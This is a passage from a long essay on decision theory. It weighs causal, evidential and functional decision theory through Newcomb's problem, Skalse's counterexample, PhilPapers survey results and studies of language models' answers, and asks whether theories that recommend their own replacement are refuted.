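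Garfinkel and Schwarz both know the opposing arguments well, and neither claims to have an answer that the other side must accept. Their admissions are good evidence that the argument has stalled at the point where the two sides' starting intuitions differ, but don't show that it must stay there, since someone may still find a premise that both sides accept.

One candidate principle is that people should not take a series of actions if they are certain that another series would leave them better off. Many standard arguments for rules of rationality rest on it. Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue that several practical principles of this kind give little guidance. The Bomb thought experiment shows the difficulty, because each side can accuse the other of choosing the worse course. People who would take Right almost always lose $100 that they could have kept, and anyone who takes Left when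 there is a bomb there dies when they could have lived.

Schmied has a different diagnosis in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026). He thinks the two sides argue about what "rational" means when they really disagree about what exists. He considers an agent that faces blackmail before it has had any chance to commit itself, and finds three ways to make sense of refusing to pay. The agent might think that other branches of reality exist and that its refusal protects it there. It might think that refusing makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead. Or it might think that it could be the abstract computation that settles whether the blackmail takes place, and not the person receiving the threat. Schmied is sympathetic to ideas like these, but points out that most people would not immediately accept any of them.

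If he is right, the debate could at least focus on where the two sides differ, though it might not end sooner, because people's intuitions about what exists also differ. Wei Dai replied that his original post on UDT had stated its metaphysics openly, including the suggestion that all mathematical structures might physically exist. He added that this doesn't help with uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Even if every possible world exists, it seems to make no sense to say that impossible ones do.

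### Better by which standard?

The arguments might also have stalled because there is no fact about which decision theory is correct, a view philosophers call anti-realism. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* compares the debate to one about the best programming language, rather than one about the chemical structure of benzene. It responds to the obvious objection, that the better theory is the one whose followers get better outcomes, by listing eight precise versions of that claim and arguing that they favour different theories. Here are four of these versions, applied to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

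| What "better" might mean | What does better |
|---|---|
| A miracle overrides the agent's makeup at the moment of choice, after the prediction | Taking both boxes, by $1,000 |
| Actual agents who make this choice end up richer | Taking one box, by $979,000 |
| A miracle changes the agent's makeup before the prediction | Taking one box, by $979,000 |
| Actual agents who adopt this theory end up richer | It depends on whether anybody rewards or punishes agents for the theory they hold |

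Once we pick a row, the answer follows from the definition and the facts of the case, so nothing is left to debate. If we don't pick one, we are relying on an everyday idea of choice that may not cover such cases. The essay illustrates this with "Floating Decision Theory", under which someone falling from the Empire State Building should choose, at the fifth floor, to float gently to the ground. Floating would have the better outcome, but it is not an option. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the choice you won't make is also unavailable in some sense, yet we are meant to treat both choices as open.

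In *Realism and Rationality* (2019), Garfinkel makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is the better algorithm if we imagine changing only one of the agents, and cooperation is better if we imagine changing both. Garfinkel sees no obvious way forward except to list several such comparisons and note which algorithm does better in each.

Schwarz uses the same point against the claim that followers of FDT do best. If we compare people who are already looking at the million in a transparent box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more. If we also count how often people reach that position, followers of FDT usually do better, though not always. Schwarz imagines a man who knows having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man would probably not exist,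 and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. Under FDT he should therefore have children, and his life will be much worse than that of a CDT follower in his place.

People can disagree even about what counts as an "outcome." One commenter on the anti-realist essay described buying a sedan for $10,000, trading it and $5 for a motorcycle, trading that and another $5 for a sports car, and selling the car for $9,995. A decision theorist would see a $15 loss with nothing to show for it, while the commenter saw $15 paid to drive three vehicles.

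Another commenter answered the whole argument by comparing decision theory to chemistry. Before people knew about elements and molecules, cooks, metalworkers and alchemists each classified materials in their own way, and it might have seemed that no classification was best. Modern chemistry was far more accurate and useful than any of them. Decision theory has already gained probability theory and game theory, and its present confusion could mean that a similar discovery is still to come. This is a good reason not to infer from today's disagreement that there will never be a best theory. But we can call modern chemistry better because it helped people predict and make materials, whereas people who argue about decision theory usually haven't said what the theory is for, as a third commenter pointed out.

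### Demands that conflict

A reader who joined Garfinkel's exchange with Bensinger compared the problem to voting. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable demands, such as that no single voter always gets their way. People want a criterion of rightness never to make things worse and never to be self-effacing, but no known criterion meets both demands. The reader asked why we should not conclude that no perfect criterion exists.

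Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is enough to show that these two demands conflict. When it can see the million, an agent that never makes things worse also takes the $1,000, but before the prediction it could expect to do better with a procedure that leaves the $1,000 behind. No criterion that judges procedures by their expected results can satisfy both demands in this case. Agents can learn from argument that they have to give up one of the demands, but they will give up the one they care about less.

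The reader did not think this makes all theories equally good, any more than Arrow's theorem makes all voting rules equally good. On this view, argument rules out many theories and leaves a few, and which of those an agent accepts depends on the demands it started with.

### Values or priors

One participant in the 2026 LessWrong discussion compared decision theories to values, citing the different successors of CDT and EDT. The participant suggested treating an AI system's decision theory as one might treat its goals. Under this approach, people could try to build systems that avoid acting on any decision theory humans might reject on reflection, and that help humans work out which one to accept.

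The participant who expected more convergence preferred a comparison with priors, the probabilities that people have before they see the evidence. People with different priors converge too, but only within classes of priors. Suppose three people wonder whether a coin has heads on both sides. One starts at 50%, another at 1%, and the last at 0%. Ten tosses all land heads. This is 1,024 times as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each person should multiply their odds by 1,024. The person who started at 50% is now at 99.9%, and the one who started at 1% is at 91%. With more tosses these two will agree almost completely, but the person who started at 0% will stay at 0% however many heads come up.

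By analogy, Carlsmith or Yudkowsky and Soares might persuade an agent that gives some credence to the idea that a predictor's model depends on the agent's own reasoning, but no number of cases will persuade an agent that rules the idea out completely. The participant's guess that all actual minds fall into one class amounts to a guess that none of them is this dogmatic about anything relevant.

The comparison makes convergence look easier than it is, because the three people agree on how to read the evidence. They all think that ten heads in a row would be unlikely with a fair coin. In decision theory, the obvious evidence does not distinguish the theories. One-boxers end up richer, but causal decision theorists always expected this. As Garfinkel points out in *Realism and Rationality*, defenders of CDT and EDT agree about how any given agent will behave and how much it will tend to earn.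 A result that two theories predict equally well should not change the odds between them. The remaining evidence is mostly intuitions about cases like Bomb and the twins, and people disagree about how much those should count.

Values, however, may be less fixed than the first participant's comparison implies. The other participant replied that people know their own values only partially and must reason at length to work out what they want. That reasoning draws on their views about evidence and decisions, so values could also converge somewhat. Both comparisons then suggest that agents will converge within groups that depend on their starting points.

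### The realist's reply

A realist holds that there are facts about what an agent should do, whatever anyone thinks. Disagreement alone does not refute this, since people have disagreed for centuries about questions that had answers. Garfinkel argues that denying such facts also has more serious consequences than many people on LessWrong realise. If there is no fact about what an agent should do, then no decision theory is correct, and neither CDT nor FDT can be closer to correct than the other. He compares anti-realists who argue about the correct theory to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one. Anti-realism also seems to undermine itself, because if there are no truths about what we should believe, it cannot be true that we should believe anti-realism.

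The reader who had brought up voting answered that people can keep using a word after finding that nothing fits it exactly. A physicist may say that two things happened at the same time and be understood, although physics has no absolute simultaneity. Similarly, "you should take one box" could be shorthand for a claim about what would follow and an expression of approval. This explains how an anti-realist can join the debate, but not how the debate would produce a single winner, because different speakers may have different claims in mind.

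Garfinkel is sympathetic to realism but does not quite call himself a realist. He finds an argument by the philosopher Sharon Street especially hard to answer. She argues that natural selection shaped human brains but did not select for accurate intuitions about what people should do. If there are facts about what people should do, it is hard to explain why our intuitions would match them.

If this objection is right, whether agents converge on a decision theory depends more on their starting intuitions than on whether any theory is correct. There could be a correct theory that some agents never find because their intuitions point elsewhere, and agents with similar intuitions could come to agree even if no theory is correct. A species that had evolved among accurate predictors might find Carlsmith's verdict obvious and MacAskill's bizarre, but its members' agreement would reflect that history.

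### What philosophers answer

David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. In 2009 they surveyed 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments, and published the results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). In 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers from a wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed the survey. About 40% of these skipped Newcomb's problem or said they did not know it well enough to answer. Among the other 1,071, 39% accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31% favoured taking one, and the rest gave another answer, such as that they were undecided.

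*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by specialism. The 48 decision theorists, who are likely to have studied the arguments closely, agreed more than respondents as a whole, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% one. Among specialists at departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, only those in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy (17 respondents) and aesthetics (14) favoured one box overall. These two groups are so small that a few different answers could have reversed the result.

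The figures for decision theorists fit the idea that argument leads people to two-boxing, but people who already found CDT attractive may have been more likely to enter the field, or students may have picked up the view from their teachers. A comparison with LessWrong makes it harder to explain the figures by argument alone. Both groups have spent years on the same few cases, yet they lean in opposite directions. MacAskill says that many people in the LessWrong community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

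The difference also does not seem to come just from a disagreement about what a person is. Some people think the dispute depends on whether you identify with your algorithm or with your body. But of 18 decision theorists who answered a question about personal identity, 67% accepted the psychological view, which *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* summarises as the idea that you are software. Either this explanation is wrong or these theorists have not applied their view of themselves to Newcomb's problem.

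The best evidence about changes of mind comes from philosophers who took part in both surveys. Bourget and Chalmers measured the "swing" towards each answer, which for a question with two main answers is half the change in the gap between them. Most swings among these philosophers were under 2 percentage points. The ten largest were all at least 3.1 points, and Newcomb's problem was not among them, so the gap between one-boxers and two-boxers changed by at most about 6 points in eleven years.

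The swing is a net figure, so it would have been zero if ten people had switched to one box and ten others to two. Spohn's change of mind shows that even specialists can switch. The survey also did not test how people respond to a new argument, since many of these philosophers may not have thought about the problem again after 2009. But if the arguments published in those years had been steadily moving informed people towards one answer, the swing would probably have been larger.

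### What language models answer

Oesterheld and colleagues also put such questions to language models in a 2024 study. Decision theorists would all accept the same answer to some of the questions but disagree on others. The models' attitudes varied considerably, and more capable models tended to favour EDT. One might take this trend as an early sign that better reasoners converge.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of cooperation between similar models, measures how alike two models are by how often they choose the same answer to questions of this kind. One question is whether an agent should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy that cannot observe its choice. Another is whether Alice, who is about to face Newcomb's transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. Two models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so only agreement well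 above that rate suggests that they are alike.

A high score on this measure would still be weak evidence of convergence on a decision theory, because it counts agreement on settled questions together with agreement on disputed ones. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have an accepted answer and 40 are disputed. Two models that answer every settled question correctly and disagree on every disputed one would match 60% of the time. Only their answers to the disputed questions bear on whether they favour the same theory.

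Agreement among models on those would also be weak evidence. Developers train most language models on heavily overlapping text, which contains philosophers' and forum users' verdicts as well as their arguments. If ten models all favour one-boxing, the arguments may have led each model to that answer, or each may be reproducing the most common opinion in its training data. In the second case, the ten answers are little more evidence than one. The link between capability and EDT has the same two explanations. A more capable model may follow the arguments better, or it may have absorbed more of the writing that defends EDT.

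A better test would start with models that disagree. Researchers could train some on text by writers who favour taking two boxes and others on text by writers who favour taking one, then confirm that the models answer differently. They could then give all the models the same good arguments, as well as bad arguments of similar length and confidence. If the models' answers converged in response to the good arguments but not the bad ones, that would be evidence of convergence by argument, at least among agents that had learned from human writing what a good argument looks like.

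## Whether a theory is refuted when it advises its own replacement

People who disagree about Bomb or the twins often end up reporting conflicting intuitions. An objection based only on a theory's own advice might be more persuasive, because the theory's defenders already accept that advice. Colin reasoned this way when he took R_CDT's advice to become a one-boxer as a sign that R_CDT was false.

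If a theory is refuted when it advises its own replacement, instrumental self-modification could lead to philosophical revision. An agent could use its theory to choose a successor, see that the successor was a different theory, conclude that the original was wrong, and look for a better one. It could do this without sharing anyone's intuitions about cases that involve burning to death.

### Self-recommending theories

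Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "not self-recommending", a term they credit to Brian Skyrms (1982) and to Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). According to Pettigrew's *On choosing how to choose* (2023), a theory is self-recommending if it permits you to choose it when you use it to decide which decision theory to use. In the notation used earlier for scoring successors, theory T is self-recommending if no procedure has a higher V_T than T's own, so a tie is enough. Otherwise, T is self-effacing.

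Whether a theory recommends itself depends on the agent's circumstances. CDT does so in a world where nobody predicts, copies or reads the minds of agents, but not when the agent expects to face a Newcomb predictor next week. Pettigrew shows that many alternatives to expected utility theory do not recommend themselves and argues that this counts against them. This claim is weaker than Colin's, because other evidence could outweigh a theory's failure to recommend itself.

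### From a good disposition to a rational act

David Gauthier defended a stronger claim in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His "constrained maximiser" keeps her side of a bargain with people she expects to keep theirs, even when she could gain by cheating. Others can tell what she is like, so they offer her bargains they would never offer a cheat, and she ends up better off. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) quotes Gauthier's standard, which is that such a disposition is rational if and only if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Gauthier added a further principle, which we will call the transfer principle, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

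Under R_CDT, it was rational for Ruth to become a one-boxer on Monday. By the transfer principle, it is then rational for her to take one box on Friday. But R_CDT implies that taking one box on Friday is irrational, so Colin concludes that R_CDT is false. Causal decision theorists accept every premise of this argument except the transfer principle.

The principle is also incomplete, because it does not settle when to judge the disposition. Greene restates Gauthier's proposal in terms of plans: if following a plan was best at some earlier time, you should now do what the plan requires. The best plan is to take one box if we judge before the prediction, and both if we judge after it. The philosopher Edward McClennen would judge from the moment the agent made a resolution. On this view, someone who first hears of the boxes after the prediction has made no resolution and so should take both,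 which is close to Son-of-CDT's exception for old predictions. Meacham would use the plan the agent would have chosen with its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. If we evaluate that plan causally, the agent must estimate, without evidence, how likely it is to be living before or after the prediction. Greene doubts that such probabilities exist.

By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that following through on a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The dying traveller passes this test when he pays $1,000 at the cash machine, because without the commitment he would be dead. Suppose instead that an agent has committed to refusing blackmail, and the researcher releases the virus anyway by mistake. Refusing costs the agent $150 million. Without the commitment it would have paid the $100 million ransom, so by Gauthier's later test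 it should not refuse. Greene notes that the later view works for assurances but fails for threats. By retreating, Gauthier concedes that a disposition can be worth having even if some of the acts it produces are irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar demand of theories. They expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they reserve the word "rational" for procedures that our best theory endorses. They give CDT credit for exposing its own flaws but do not consider it a strong candidate for the correct theory. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares find this hard to accept, and imagine parents hiding decision theory textbooks from their children in case the children come to believe the "correct" theory and do worse.

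The textbooks would be embarrassing for a causal decision theorist, but parents could have the same reason to hide any truth that someone punished people for believing. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the claim that followers of FDT get more utility, not on self-endorsement, and they say they would endorse self-binding if it were needed to get more. Whether followers of FDT do get more depends on which agents and situations one compares, as the list of meanings of "better" showed.

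Rob Bensinger's version of the objection targets Son-of-CDT, the procedure CDT would replace itself with. He argues that CDT's main attraction was that it never tells an agent to make things worse. Son-of-CDT, in his view, lacks that feature and makes an unprincipled exception for old correlations. He asks why an agent that has already given up that feature would not adopt UDT instead. Ben Garfinkel replies that a procedure's elegance has little bearing on whether the criterion that recommends it is true.

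Garfinkel is right about procedures, since a true criterion could recommend very untidy habits to someone in untidy circumstances. Causal decision theorists don't treat Son-of-CDT as a criterion of rightness. If they did, Bensinger's point would be a good objection, because what is rational for two people facing the same boxes would depend on when each first had the power to rewrite themselves. But the point also limits Colin's inference. CDT's advice favours Son-of-CDT, so even if that advice shows that R_CDT is false, it doesn't support R_FDT. To reach R_FDT, Colin needs something more, such as a preference for simple criteria.

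### Consumer magazines

The best argument that self-recommendation matters comes from related work on inductive methods, which are rules for turning evidence into degrees of belief. People can use an inductive method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including the one they are using. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), compared this to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. If *Consumer Bulletin* advised its readers to buy *Consumer Reports* instead, they could no longer trust the *Bulletin* completely.

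Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Someone who trusts a method that isn't immodest believes that some rival is more accurate. If they want accuracy, they should switch to that rival, and keep switching until they reach an immodest method. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but not sufficient, because it is too easy to achieve. For example, a fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable may well see that they are.

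The test can also favour a terrible method. Lewis applied it to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and that s_i of the s things observed so far are of kind i. The probability that the next thing is of kind i is then

(s_i + λ/k) ÷ (s + λ),

where λ is a number that measures how cautiously the method learns. After one draw from an urn of red and blue balls, which happens to be red, a method with λ = 2 gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is red. With λ = 0 the probability is 1, so a single ball produces certainty. Lewis proved that, with Carnap's measure of accuracy, exactly one of these methods is immodest on any given evidence. When everything in the sample is of the same kind, that method is λ = 0.

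Lewis kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested reconsidering the other assumptions, such as how to measure accuracy. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), he reported Stephen Spielman's remedy, which was to ignore circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out when estimating accuracy. This small change makes every method in the family immodest on any evidence, whereas before only one could be.

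Lewis's argument carries over to decision theory only in part. It works for belief because methods of forming beliefs estimate accuracy, which is also what makes such methods good. CDT recommends Son-of-CDT for the expected effects of adopting it, not for greater accuracy about which acts are rational. The closest equivalent of Lewis's measure is how often a procedure picks the act that is rational according to R_CDT. P_CDT always picks that act, so CDT is immodest by this measure.

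His magazines can illustrate the difference. Suppose a rich eccentric pays $1,000 to everyone who cancels the *Bulletin*. An honest *Bulletin* would advise its readers to cancel, but that advice would give them no reason to trust its toaster ratings any less.

The point about stability does carry over. An agent that runs P_CDT, expects to meet predictors, and can rewrite itself will stop running P_CDT. Someone who thinks the whole purpose of a decision theory is to get good results for the agents who use it will say that Lewis's argument applies in full, because good results are to a decision theory what accuracy is to an inductive method. A causal decision theorist rejects the comparison, because R_CDT is a claim about which acts are rational, not a tool for getting rich.

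### Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a true theory of rationality could imply that people should make themselves irrational. He named his main example after the economist Thomas Schelling, who had studied how threats work. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start killing his children unless he opens a safe full of gold. The man has called the police, but they are fifteen minutes away. If he hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family to stop them from describing his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show he is serious.

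The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short while. He staggers about, asking the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, and he is unlikely to write down the robber's number plate, so the robber's best course is to run.

Suppose the man thought the chance of a killing was 80% if he gave up the gold and 70% if he refused. Suppose also that if he takes the drug, there is a 10% chance that the robber kills someone and a 5% chance that the man does. The drug then reduces the danger from at least 70% to about 15%, and Parfit held that taking it would be rational on any plausible theory. The case has no predictor to make CDT and its rivals disagree. A follower of FDT might hope to ignore threats while staying sane, but this robber cannot read minds, and only visible madness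 will convince him that threats are useless.

So every theory discussed here advises the man to stop following it for a while. If that refuted a theory, it would refute them all. The transfer principle has a worse problem, because it implies that a father who begs a robber to kill his children is acting rationally. Gauthier's later test doesn't rule this out either, since the father is better off for having taken the drug and acted under its influence.

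A defender of the transfer principle could reply that it covers only ways of deliberating, and that the drugged man is not deliberating, but a bad way of deliberating can be rewarded too. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who rewards exactly those agents who pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Becoming such an agent could be very profitable, but they agree that this would not make alphabetical choice correct. Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about beliefs. If a superintelligence paid millions to people who believed that Paris was in Ohio, acquiring the belief might be worth it, but the belief would still be false. With a big enough reward, it can be rational to become almost any kind of agent. Carlsmith, who rejects CDT for other reasons, concludes that anyone arguing from self-modification needs to specify which modifications count.

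Garfinkel defends R_CDT from this objection by comparing it with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. Many people think utilitarianism is self-effacing, because calculating welfare takes time and other people react badly to anyone known to reason that way. Philosophers do not usually think this refutes utilitarianism, and Garfinkel sees no reason to be stricter with decision theories.

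Bensinger noted that a utilitarian who adopts rules of thumb can keep utilitarianism in the background and check the rules against it from time to time, whereas CDT advises an agent to give up CDT at every level. Slow calculation also explains much of utilitarianism's self-effacement but none of CDT's, since CDT would give the same advice to an agent with unlimited computing power. The parallel is closer when utilitarianism's self-effacement results from other people's reactions. If people refuse to trust anyone who would break a promise whenever doing so increased total welfare, and can tell who would, then even a utilitarian with perfect foresight has a reason to give up utilitarianism at every level.

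In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes getting the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A blackmailer will avoid a man so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay. Clones who care as much about each other as about themselves will cooperate under CDT, like the copies that both wanted the highest total. A selfish agent that expects to be copied could therefore use CDT to decide to become unselfish first. Nobody would infer from this that the agent had been mistaken about what it wanted. If CDT's advice to replace a preference does not show that the preference was wrong, its advice to replace a decision procedure must differ in some relevant way to show that CDT's criterion was wrong.

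One defence of CDT goes too far in the other direction. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) discuss a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She enjoys each piece, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Taking one more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so she should take each piece whatever she does about the others. By that reasoning she takes them all. The three philosophers hold that if a rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, this does not count against the rule. Meacham argues that we should reject their claim because it has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. It would excuse almost any self-effacing rule, however badly it served agents who had no drug, no access to their own code and no warning. Parfit's argument needs only the more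 modest claim that such failures are not decisive against a rule.

### Fair tests

FDT can also recommend its own replacement, as it did in the example where people burn its followers at the stake. Schwarz makes the same point about design, arguing that an engineer would be wise not to build an FDT agent in a world where someone punishes followers of FDT. Similar cases can be constructed for any criterion that judges procedures by their expected results.

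Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and reply that such tests break their fairness assumption, which requires that the agent's beliefs are accurate and that the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only whether you will take one box, not why. They consider it unfair to punish people for running FDT or to reward people who would take both boxes in some other problem, and they rule out Newcomb's Revenge on the same grounds. As far as they know, FDT never recommends its own replacement in fair problems, and CDT does.

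Greene makes a similar distinction. A test is "theory-extensional" if its rewards make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu medicine, the patients on a placebo would do better, but we would learn nothing about whether the medicine treats flu. Greene also points out that Newcomb's predictor rewards predicted one-boxing, not irrationality, contrary to a common complaint. A prize for irrationality would be a different problem.

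This reply separates Newcomb's predictor from a persecutor of causal decision theorists, but a two-boxer can still deny that the outcome depends only on behaviour. One two-boxer can leave with $1,001,000 and another with $1,000, depending on what was in the opaque box, which neither could change when choosing. Schwarz argues that there is no independent standard of fairness by which FDT always does best. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about what an outcome depends on, and so about which tests are fair.

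Skalse's *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) describes a harder case for the fair-test reply. The case can be constructed for any decision theory, here called XDT. An agent may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

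| What XDT permits | Opaque box | Follower of XDT gets | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

No matter which acts XDT permits, following it does not guarantee the best available result, but following some other theory does. Nobody has predicted the agent or looked at its code. Whoever fills the boxes needs to work out what XDT permits, but not who will choose or how they will decide. Every agent faces the same boxes and gets the same amount for the same act.

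Let XDT be FDT. If FDT's output were "opaque", its followers would find an empty box, so FDT recommends the transparent box and its followers get $1,000. The opaque box therefore holds $2,000. If a follower of FDT can rewrite itself before it reaches the boxes, and their contents depend only on what FDT permits in the choice between them, it gains an extra $1,000 by becoming an agent that takes the opaque box. FDT then recommends its own replacement in a problem where the only thing about the agent that affects the payment is what it does.

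Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate a problem like this in a footnote. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This seems unfair to Fiona, and they suggest comparing her result with the one Carl, who follows CDT, would get in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They admit that they don't know how to convert, in general, a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another.

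Skalse considers a more principled reply, that the two agents face different problems. If they know which theories they follow, they can predict their own choices, so they have different beliefs about what will happen if they take a given box. But this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent who knows its own theory can infer that the opaque box is probably full, and a CDT agent who knows its own can infer that it is probably empty. A rule that disqualified Skalse's comparison would therefore also disqualify the comparison between rich one-boxers and poor two-boxers, which is a large part of the case for FDT.

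Another reply is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would have got nothing if it had recommended the opaque one. Skalse thinks this might work, but points out that an agent following a different theory would surely not be wrong to take the $2,000. What is rational would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. A causal decision theorist could similarly defend two-boxers who find the opaque box empty.

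Nobody has yet defined fairness in a way that counts Newcomb's problem as fair and Skalse's as unfair, and that would seem reasonable to someone who had not already chosen a side. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate test, and treats success as a matter of degree, so that a theory is a better guide if it does better across the problems under study. On that approach, CDT's self-effacement counts against it to a degree that depends on how common and how important the problems are in which it happens. Carlsmith similarly proposes counting only modifications whose advantages are robust. An agent would have good reason to worry about a theory that advised its own replacement in most of the situations the agent was likely to meet, but little reason to worry if the theory did so only when faced with a single invented predictor.

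### The premise a refutation needs

CDT's advice to replace itself matters to anyone who designs agents, but it does not show that R_CDT contradicts itself. Andreou argues in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that evaluations of acts and of ways of deliberating agree as long as we evaluate both as wholes or both moment by moment. In Ruth's case, considered on Monday as a single course of action, becoming a one-boxer and then taking one box is better than staying a two-boxer and taking both. Considered on Friday, taking one box is worse by $1,000, and so is keeping a procedure that takes one box. The apparent conflict comes from comparing Monday's verdict on the procedure with Friday's verdict on the act.

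To refute R_CDT, Colin has to add that Monday's verdict determines whether Friday's act is rational. Greene compares this to choosing what an experiment should vary. Varying the act favours taking two boxes, while varying the agent's decision theory favours taking one. Greene prefers to vary the theory, because it is odd to think of rationality as a handicap, like bad luck or false beliefs. The transfer principle reflects the same preference, and so does Yudkowsky and Soares's decision to reserve "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses.

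Once Colin assumes that the best procedure determines which acts are rational, CDT's advice about successors adds little, because R_CDT is then wrong about Friday whether or not Ruth ever had a chance to rewrite herself. Without that premise, a causal decision theorist can accept every figure in Ruth's calculation and still believe R_CDT. The objection therefore still depends on disputed intuitions, because people who find Guaranteed Payoffs or Don't Make Things Worse obvious will reject the premise for the same reason they would pay $100 to avoid the bomb.

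CDT's advice to abandon CDT may still change some minds. Someone who has only thought about single choices may not have noticed that the best decision procedure can select an act that isn't the best, and this advice is a striking way to learn it. Colin and Garfinkel agree about what CDT recommends but disagree about how strange it is for a true theory to recommend it.

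## Whether an agent can be argued out of the theory it acts on

Some people doubt that being convinced of a decision theory is different from modifying oneself to follow it. In an online discussion of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky described Son-of-CDT as a crippled version of that theory. One commenter replied that every follower of the timeless theory was once something else, so an agent that used to follow CDT and rewrote itself is no different in principle from an adult who didn't understand the theory as a child and follows it now.

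The commenter is right that both changes have causes, and that nobody should reject a theory because its followers used to believe something else. But the agent arrives at the new theory differently in each case. The child did not rank the available theories by their expected payoff under CDT and adopt the highest-ranked one. If she had, and could have written any procedure she liked, she would have written one with an exception for predictions made before she chose it.

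By the end of the exchange, the commenter thought that the two sides had assumed different powers of self-modification. Yudkowsky's CDT agent can specify its successor's choices in any detail, while the commenter's agent picks a theory and then leaves it unmodified. If the only options are CDT and FDT, a CDT agent that expects to meet new predictors should usually pick FDT, because it loses only $1,000 on each old prediction. Persuasion resembles this choice between whole theories, since an argument for FDT contains no exception for predictions made before the agent was persuaded.

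### In the code or among the beliefs

An agent's decision theory may be fixed in its procedure or held as a belief. If causal decision theory is fixed in its procedure, the agent compares its options by their causal effects, whatever it learns. A proof that R_FDT is true would teach it a fact about rationality but wouldn't change what its acts can cause, so it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that holds its theory as a belief chooses by whichever criterion it currently thinks is correct, so a good argument can change its choices.

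Idealised maximisers are agents of the first kind. In the 2012 discussion of Armstrong's paper, a commenter argued that an agent with a goal in the strict sense would never abandon it for philosophical reasons, because doing so would not serve the goal. Dai answered that such an agent would not change its decision theory for philosophical reasons either, and that this might limit its power.

The commenter also described a maximiser that intrinsically cares about some feature of its own goals, such as their consistency, and might keep revising them until they had that feature. Similarly, an agent could follow CDT but also want to act on whichever criterion of rightness is true. It would have a reason to listen to arguments, and would do so if it cared about this more than about the money it expected to lose. But its designers would have to give it that desire, because CDT doesn't include it.

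People fit the second description better, though not perfectly. Dai doubted that humans have goals in the strict sense. He thought they have habits and loosely worded values, but no well-defined decision theory that they run. If so, an argument has no fixed rule to overcome, and Spohn's change of mind shows that arguments can persuade even a specialist. But habits can outlast beliefs, so a person might accept R_FDT in a seminar and still take both boxes when she sees the money.

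It is harder to say which description fits a trained AI system. Developers do not write a decision theory into a language model, and the model's answers to questions about Newcomb's problem do not establish how it would choose when something was at stake. An argument may change what the model does for the rest of a conversation, but the change will not last unless it is stored or trained into the model. Researchers could learn more by giving a system an argument and watching its choices in a task that never mentions decision theory. If its stated view changed but its choices did not, its theory would be closer to the first kind.

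### The price of listening

Even an agent that could be convinced has to decide whether to listen. Suppose an agent follows CDT because it believes R_CDT, and can also rewrite its own code. As in the earlier example with two pairs of boxes, one predictor examined the agent yesterday and another will examine it tomorrow. Today someone offers to explain an argument, and the agent correctly expects that hearing it would make it follow FDT. Until it hears the argument, the agent judges every act by CDT, including listening.

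If the agent does nothing, it will take both boxes from both predictors. If it listens, it expects to gain $979,000 from tomorrow's predictor and to lose $1,000 on yesterday's, so listening is worth $978,000 more than doing nothing. But if it rewrites itself as Son-of-CDT and refuses to listen, it gains the full $979,000. With m old predictions and n new ones, the two options compare with doing nothing as follows:

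- Listen and become a follower of FDT: $979,000 × n − $1,000 × m
- Become Son-of-CDT and don't listen: $979,000 × n

The second option is better by $1,000 for every old prediction. The agent should therefore, by its own standard, rewrite itself and decline to hear the argument, whether or not the argument is sound.

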